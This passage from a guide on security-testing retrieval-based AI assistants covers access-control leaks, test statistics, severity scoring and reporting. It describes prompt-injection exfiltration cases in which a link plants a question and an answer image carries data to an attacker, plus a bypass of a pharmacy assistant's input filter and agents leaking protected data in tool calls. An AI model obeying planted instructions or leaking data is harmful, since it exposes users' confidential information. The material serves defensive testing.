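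The other objection comes from Bhatt and colleagues' proposed rule that everyone who receives a result must have the right to read its sources. The attacker received the email title without that right, so the system failed under this rule. The rule captures what the victim cares about, but the retriever couldn't have enforced it, because the victim was the only known recipient when the search ran. The attacker's address became a destination only when the browser loaded the image.

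It therefore makes more sense to say that retrieval isolation held and confidentiality failed. That description also helps developers find the right code to fix. Varonis recommends making answers safe as the browser displays them and reviewing approved sites that fetch web addresses for users. A stricter permission filter would not have prevented the leak, because the victim was entitled to see every result. Isolation still limited the loss, as it does with any prompt injection.

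The ChatGPT case differs because two accounts could exchange data through a server that should have kept them apart. The data again came from the victim's own account, but isolation between the accounts had failed before anyone read an email.

Other products have had the same weakness as Copilot. Varonis found that a link could also place a question in Rovo's chat, with no warning that it came from outside. The Hacker News (2026) describes a one-click attack that extracted a private API key from a Confluence wiki. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July. The article too concludes that the risk was to data the victim could access, and that nobody had shown a way to bypass permissions across a whole tenant.

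To test for this in the contract assistant, the tester prepares a link containing a question that asks for a marker in the Alder contract, opens it as Ana and sees whether the question runs without her consent. A second question asks for an answer containing an image whose address includes the marker and points to a server the tester controls. The tester has to record network traffic from the first word of the answer, because in SearchLeak the data had already been sent before the finished answer appeared. If the browser blocks requests to the server, the tester checks each approved site for a function that fetches addresses on request.

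## What counts as a finding, and how sure a tester can be

By the end of these tests, the tester has a large pile of retrieval traces, answers and logs, most of which show nothing wrong. A finding is a result that contradicts the authorisation matrix and that somebody else can check. OWASP asks testers to include the steps that reproduce it and how often those steps succeed. For a leak of the Alder contract to Ben, the record might look like this:

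| Part of the record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | Ben, from Alder's sales team, using his own login |
| Request | A keyword search for "supply contract notice period", with the time and the exact text sent |
| Result | Page 14 of the Alder contract, containing the marker KORVEL-8T2Q6M4Z |
| Expected result | Deny, according to the authorisation matrix |
| Control | Ana runs the same search and gets the same chunk |
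| Rate | The chunk in 5 of 5 searches, and the marker in 3 of 20 chat answers |
| Versions | The application, model and index in use at the time |

The tester doesn't need Ana's control to prove this leak, but will need it for the retest, because a repair that hides the contract from everyone would also make Ben's search return nothing.

### Telling a leak from an invention

If Ben asks about Alder's contract, the model may reply that the notice period is 60 days without having seen the contract. A tester who reports that reply as a leak won't convince the developers. If the reply contains the marker, the tester can realistically rule out a lucky guess, because the marker's last eight characters are drawn at random from an alphabet of 32 and have about 1.1 trillion possible values.

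The tester can spoil this evidence by accident. To test keyword search, Ben may have to type the marker, and the model can then repeat it from his question. It is safer to put two markers in each section, search for one and look for the other in the answer.

A missing marker proves much less than a present one, because the model may have paraphrased the clause. When the marker is missing, the tester looks for the contract's invented facts, such as its 83-day notice period. A model could output "83" by chance, though 30, 60 or 90 would be much more likely. If the output also includes the contract's invented late fee of €4,170, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

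Researchers sometimes count leaks by similarity of wording instead. *LeakDojo* counts one when the answer reproduces more than about half of a retrieved chunk, with the words in the same order. This suits its purpose of measuring how much retrieved text a model repeats, but it would be a bad test of the boundary between Alder and Birch. Suppose both contracts say "Either party may end this agreement by giving 83 days' written notice", except that Birch's has 67. Eleven of the twelve words match, so if Chloe's assistant quoted her own contract, the score against Alder's clause would be 0.92.

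The answer and the trace together usually show what happened:

| In Ben's answer | In the trace | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The marker | The forbidden chunk | The search leaked the chunk and the model repeated it |
| No marker | The forbidden chunk | The search leaked the chunk, which is already a finding |
| The marker | No forbidden chunk | Another route leaked it, such as a cache, or Ben's question contained it |
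| "60 days" | No forbidden chunk | The model probably made it up |
| "83 days" and "€4,170" | No trace available | Almost certainly a leak, from an unknown place |

### Pass or fail for the retriever, a rate for the model

A tester can often judge the retriever after a few searches, because the same search of the same index tends to return the same chunks. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) built several kinds of index five times each from the same embeddings and ran the same queries. All five runs returned the same results in the same order, even for approximate indexes, and the same was true when they spread the index over four machines.

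They had fixed the random seeds, and a live service may give less consistent results, for example if one copy of the index lags behind another. The tester can run each search five times to check. OWASP fails a retriever that returns any unauthorised chunk, so if Ben gets the clause in even one search out of 20, the retriever has failed, though the rate is a clue to the cause.

A finding about model behaviour does need a rate. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), AI agents copied protected information into their tool calls in 60 of 120 sessions, or 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 41.2 to 58.8 per cent. When an agent leaked, it leaked an average of 3.25 of the four protected fields in the profile. All the model configurations leaked at least once, but the paper rightly doesn't rank them, because there were only six sessions for each combination of model and policy.

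Testers tend to have small samples too. If the marker appears in 3 of Ben's 20 chat answers, the observed rate is 15 per cent, but the same kind of interval runs from about 5 to 36 per cent. It is therefore better to report "3 of 20" than "15 per cent".

The success rate also depends on the test conditions, including the language of the prompts. Liu and colleagues cite a filter that blocked attempts in English to extract private data but let through 7.5 per cent of attempts in Arabic and 17.5 per cent in Swahili.

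When the model writes its own searches, it won't always word them the same way, so the tester needs to report retrieval results as a rate. The tester can still judge queries sent directly to the retrieval system as pass or fail, and then report how often the chat interface retrieves the forbidden chunk.

### How much a clean run can rule out

Suppose each probe has the same chance *p* of causing a leak, whatever the other probes do. The chance that *n* probes all come back clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

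$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Probes without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

The middle two rows are the numbers of cross-tenant and injection probes that Arceo and Narsing sent to each version of their system. A result of zero leaks is compatible with leak rates of up to about 1 per cent for the cross-tenant probes and 3.3 per cent for the injection probes. If the true rate were above the bound, a test of that size would find at least one leak at least 95 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the bound.

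One per cent is not a reassuring limit for an assistant that answers thousands of questions a day. Take the 0.2 per cent leak rate from the simulated filter bugs in *Beyond Similarity Search*. The chance that 300 probes would all miss such a leak is

$$0.998^{300} \approx 0.55$$

A tester would probably miss it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about 1,500 probes.

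The comparison that produced the figure was two leaks against none, and the same arithmetic weakens it further. A filter with a leak rate of 0.2 per cent would still get through a run of 1,000 without a leak about 14 per cent of the time.

### Why routes matter more than the number of questions

All of these calculations treat probes as independent draws, but software faults rarely behave like that. If keyword search skips the permission filter, Ben's keyword searches for forbidden content will leak every time and his vector searches never will. The tester could send 300 vector searches, find no leaks and calculate an upper bound of 1 per cent on the leak rate, yet miss a fault that one keyword search would have found.

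Statisticians have a partial correction for probes that resemble one another. If the probes come in groups of *m*, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1, then *n* probes are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the 300 questions are really 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to the filter, then ρ is 1, the effective number is 30, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But the correction can't account for a route the tester never tried. If every test used vector search, for example, the results contain no information about keyword search.

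*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from a live product. The researchers' company runs MemClaw, a service where AI agents store and share notes. Each customer's agents belong to groups called fleets, and some notes are private to one fleet or one agent. The researchers created four fleets of six agents, and one agent in each fleet wrote two secrets containing markers. All 24 agents then tried to read all eight secrets, which made 192 probes. The access rules allowed 28 of these reads and forbade the other 164.

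Fetching notes by identifier returned all 164 forbidden ones. This wasn't yet a finding, because the probes used a key that was entitled to read everything belonging to that customer. The researchers then made a few requests with keys tied to individual agents. A request from an agent without the right to read across fleets returned another fleet's note. The server had identified the agent but checked only the customer when it allowed the request.

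That single request, with the right identity on the right route, established what 164 requests with the wrong key could not. A separate experiment on the same service had found no leaks between fleets in 80 searches. Margalit and colleagues put the upper bound on the leak rate at 4.6 per cent, using a slightly more cautious formula than the one above. That bound did not apply to the other route, or even to other searches. In the main experiment, search returned 72 of the 164 forbidden notes.

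For the contract assistant, this is a reason to try every route, kind of identity and document source before repeating any of them many times. Suppose one of the product's ten routes has no filter, and each route is equally likely to be the faulty one. A tester who tries eight routes has an 80 per cent chance of trying the faulty one, and sending more questions through the same eight won't raise that chance. All 48 access decisions in Arceo and Narsing's check were correct. That result may be worth more than you'd expect from 48 cases, because the check varied the permissions as well as the questions.

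Repeating a probe many times helps find faults that depend on chance, such as a reused database connection that sometimes carries the previous user's identity, or a model that occasionally drops a filter. A tester can start with a few probes on each route, then run hundreds of repetitions where the design gives some reason to expect an intermittent fault.

The test program can also produce a false zero. In a separate test of how MemClaw handles contradictory notes, Margalit and colleagues at first recorded no detections in 200 attempts, because their program read the result before the server had written it. When they fetched the notes later, they found 98 detections. A tester could make the same mistake by searching a trace before the logging system has finished writing it, but positive controls should catch this.

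### How serious is a leak?

Severity depends mainly on which boundary the data crossed, how much of it an attacker could get, how much effort that takes and how long the exposure lasts. OWASP similarly ranks faults in retrieval systems by whether they cross a trust boundary and whether they affect one document or a shared source. If the system can take actions, OWASP also considers what those actions could do.

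| Finding | Boundary | Amount | Effort | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search has no filter | Tenants and colleagues | The whole index, a few chunks at a time | One ordinary question | Until repaired |
| A citation shows Ben the contract's title | Colleagues | One title | One ordinary question | Until repaired |
| Ana keeps her access after leaving the legal team | Colleagues | Documents she could already read, plus any new ones | None | Up to 27 hours |
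| Ben can label a file as Birch's | Tenants | No disclosure, but false text reaches Chloe | An altered upload | Until somebody deletes the file |

The first is clearly the worst. The order of the other three depends on the owner. A title may be trivial or reveal a merger, and 27 hours matters a great deal if Ana has just joined a competitor.

A low success rate shouldn't reduce a finding's severity much, because an attacker can usually try again. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OWASP also warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome merely because testers seldom saw it.

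Many reports give a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on assumptions about how people use the software. For example, Spring gives a high score of 8.6 to CVE-2026-22729, the Spring AI flaw that let user input rewrite a permission filter. That score assumes the attacker needs no privileges, but Spring's own description of the flaw refers to authenticated users, who need a login. NVD repeats the description without adding a score.

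Cybersecurity Help's *#VU124651 Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an Expression Language Statement* (2026) rates the same flaw as medium. It assumes that the attacker has a login, but that isn't the only difference. It also assumes a low loss of confidentiality where Spring assumes a high one, adds a low loss of integrity, and uses a newer version of the scale. Recalculating Spring's score with other assumptions shows how much each one matters:

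| Assumptions, on Spring's version of the scale | Score | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No login needed, and the damage extends beyond the faulty component | 8.6 | High |
| Login needed, otherwise the same | 7.7 | High |
| Login needed, and the damage stays within the component | 6.5 | Medium |

The login alone therefore doesn't explain the gap between high and medium. Spring may have scored the worst plausible use of its framework, since a developer could put the flawed filter behind a public search page. The tester knows more about the contract assistant than Spring does. Ben needs a login, so "no privileges" is wrong. But he could read other companies' contracts, so a low loss of confidentiality seems wrong too. A score of 7.7 is easier to defend than either published rating.

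The report should state these assumptions next to the score, so that an owner who knows the index holds only public brochures can justify lowering the score.

### What goes into the report

If one missing filter lets Ben retrieve forbidden content in 12 places, the report should contain one finding with 12 examples. Developers need to know the cause, and reporting 12 findings would make the product look worse than one with two unrelated faults. A missing filter and a wrongly copied ACL should be separate findings even if both exposed the same contract, because they need different repairs and fixing one could hide the other until the next test.

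The report also has to list what the tester didn't test, since OWASP counts an untested document source as a finding. An entry might say that the wiki connector went untested because the owner couldn't supply a second wiki account, that the connector supplies about a third of the index, and that the test would take a day once the account exists. Any CVSS score for this entry would be a guess. It belongs in a separate list, with a person responsible for each item, so that it isn't counted as a confirmed leak or overlooked in an appendix.

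When a test finds no leaks, the report should say how many attempts the tester made, which routes they tried and which identities they used. "No leaks in 300 vector searches as Ben; keyword search not tested" is much more useful than "retrieval isolation: pass".

### The retest, and a test for every release

Margalit and colleagues disclosed the fault in MemClaw, and the developers fixed it the next day. The researchers then sent 96 requests, with a separate key for each agent. All 36 attempts by agents without the right to read across fleets failed, and all 36 by agents with that right succeeded. The server also reported forbidden notes as "not found", so it no longer revealed that they existed.

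Nobody can now reproduce the original fault on the live service, so the evidence for it is a dated test result and the researchers' reading of the code. The researchers were also testing their own company's product, although they published their logs. To have stronger evidence, a commissioned tester should save the full request, response and trace before telling the developers, or keep a copy of the faulty version.

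The retest should use the same index and embedding model as the original test. Wang and Tallent added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920, and roughly a fifth of the top 50 results for each query dropped out. The remaining results kept their order, so the new documents had only displaced others. If the owner adds documents between the test and the retest, Alder's clause could drop out of Ben's results in the same way, and it would look as if the missing filter had been added. A new embedding model would change the results more, since the models they compared agreed on only about half of the top 50.

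The number of repetitions needed to confirm a repair to the model's behaviour depends on the original failure rate. If Ben got the marker in 3 of 20 answers and the true rate was 15 per cent, a repair that changed nothing would still be followed by 20 clean answers 4 per cent of the time. If the true rate was 5 per cent, this would happen 36 per cent of the time, and the tester would need 59 clean answers to bring the chance below 5 per cent.

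Each confirmed leak should then become an automated test:

1. Write the forbidden read as a script and run it on the faulty version. It should fail there, which proves that it can detect the leak.
2. Run it on the repaired version with the same index. It should now pass.
3. Add the matching permitted read, so that the test also fails if the repair blocks Ana.
4. Add the same read through the other routes.
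5. Run all of these on every release, and after changes to connectors, groups or the index.

Docker's *Permission-Aware RAG* (2026) is a guest post that promotes SpiceDB, a system for storing and checking permissions. Its tests use the real SpiceDB instead of an imitation. Each run starts a fresh copy, loads the access rules for three invented users and three documents, and deletes everything afterwards, so permissions from an earlier run can't affect the result.

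The example questions are too easy, however. Charlie, who may read only the public document, searches for "public" and gets it. He might get the same result with no permission check, because the other two documents, a roadmap and a customer playbook, don't match his question. A useful test would have Charlie search for "roadmap" and would fail if the roadmap came back. The post also briefly outlines a test that checks for a forbidden document. That test, too, needs a question that would retrieve the document if the filter were missing.

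A release should be stopped if the retriever returns even one chunk that the user isn't allowed to see. That rule is too strict for tests of whether the model obeys planted instructions, because a model that obeys them occasionally will pass one night and fail the next without any change to the product. For those tests, the owner can set a maximum failure rate and require enough repetitions to measure the actual rate.

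### What testing firms find, and how much gets fixed

The largest set of figures comes from Cobalt, which passed its test data to a research firm for analysis. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests over five years, at nearly 3,000 organisations:

| Measure | AI and LLM tests | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings rated high risk | 32% | 12% across all tests |
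| High-risk findings fixed | 38% | 21% for AI and LLM tests a year earlier |

That is the lowest repair rate for any type of test, although it has nearly doubled in a year. The typical organisation fixes 86 per cent of its high-risk findings across all types of test. The fastest organisations fix half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth take 249 days.

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's technology chief, Gunter Ollman, attributes the low rate largely to faults in the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. That is plausible for prompt injection but a weak explanation for failures of retrieval isolation, because the missing filter or wrong ACL is usually in software or settings that the owner or its supplier controls. Ollman also advises customers to limit the damage by blocking the models'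 access to data, as a retrieval filter does.

These figures describe Cobalt's customers, who chose which applications to test, and Cobalt's testers helped decide what counted as high risk. The headline numbers also combine leaks between users with prompt injection and all other findings. Some of the difference in repair rates may exist because many AI findings are probably recent, so their owners have had less time to fix them.

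To supplement the test data, Cobalt surveyed about 450 security professionals. One in five said that their organisation had experienced an LLM security incident in the past year, but 18 per cent were unsure and 19 per cent preferred not to answer, so the true share could be much higher. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) found that 78 per cent of security teams had known automated tools to miss real flaws. The figure is believable, but Cobalt has a commercial interest in it because it sells testing by humans.

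Kroll, another firm that sells such tests, reports in *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) that it completed more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI in 2025 and frequently found prompt injection, but it gives no percentages. One client was an online pharmacy whose assistant retrieved drug fact sheets. Kroll's testers got past the filter that screened incoming questions and made the assistant give inaccurate information about drugs. None of the five cases the report describes involves a search that returned another customer's documents. Such leaks may be rare, clients may not have asked for the test, or Kroll may have chosen to describe other cases.
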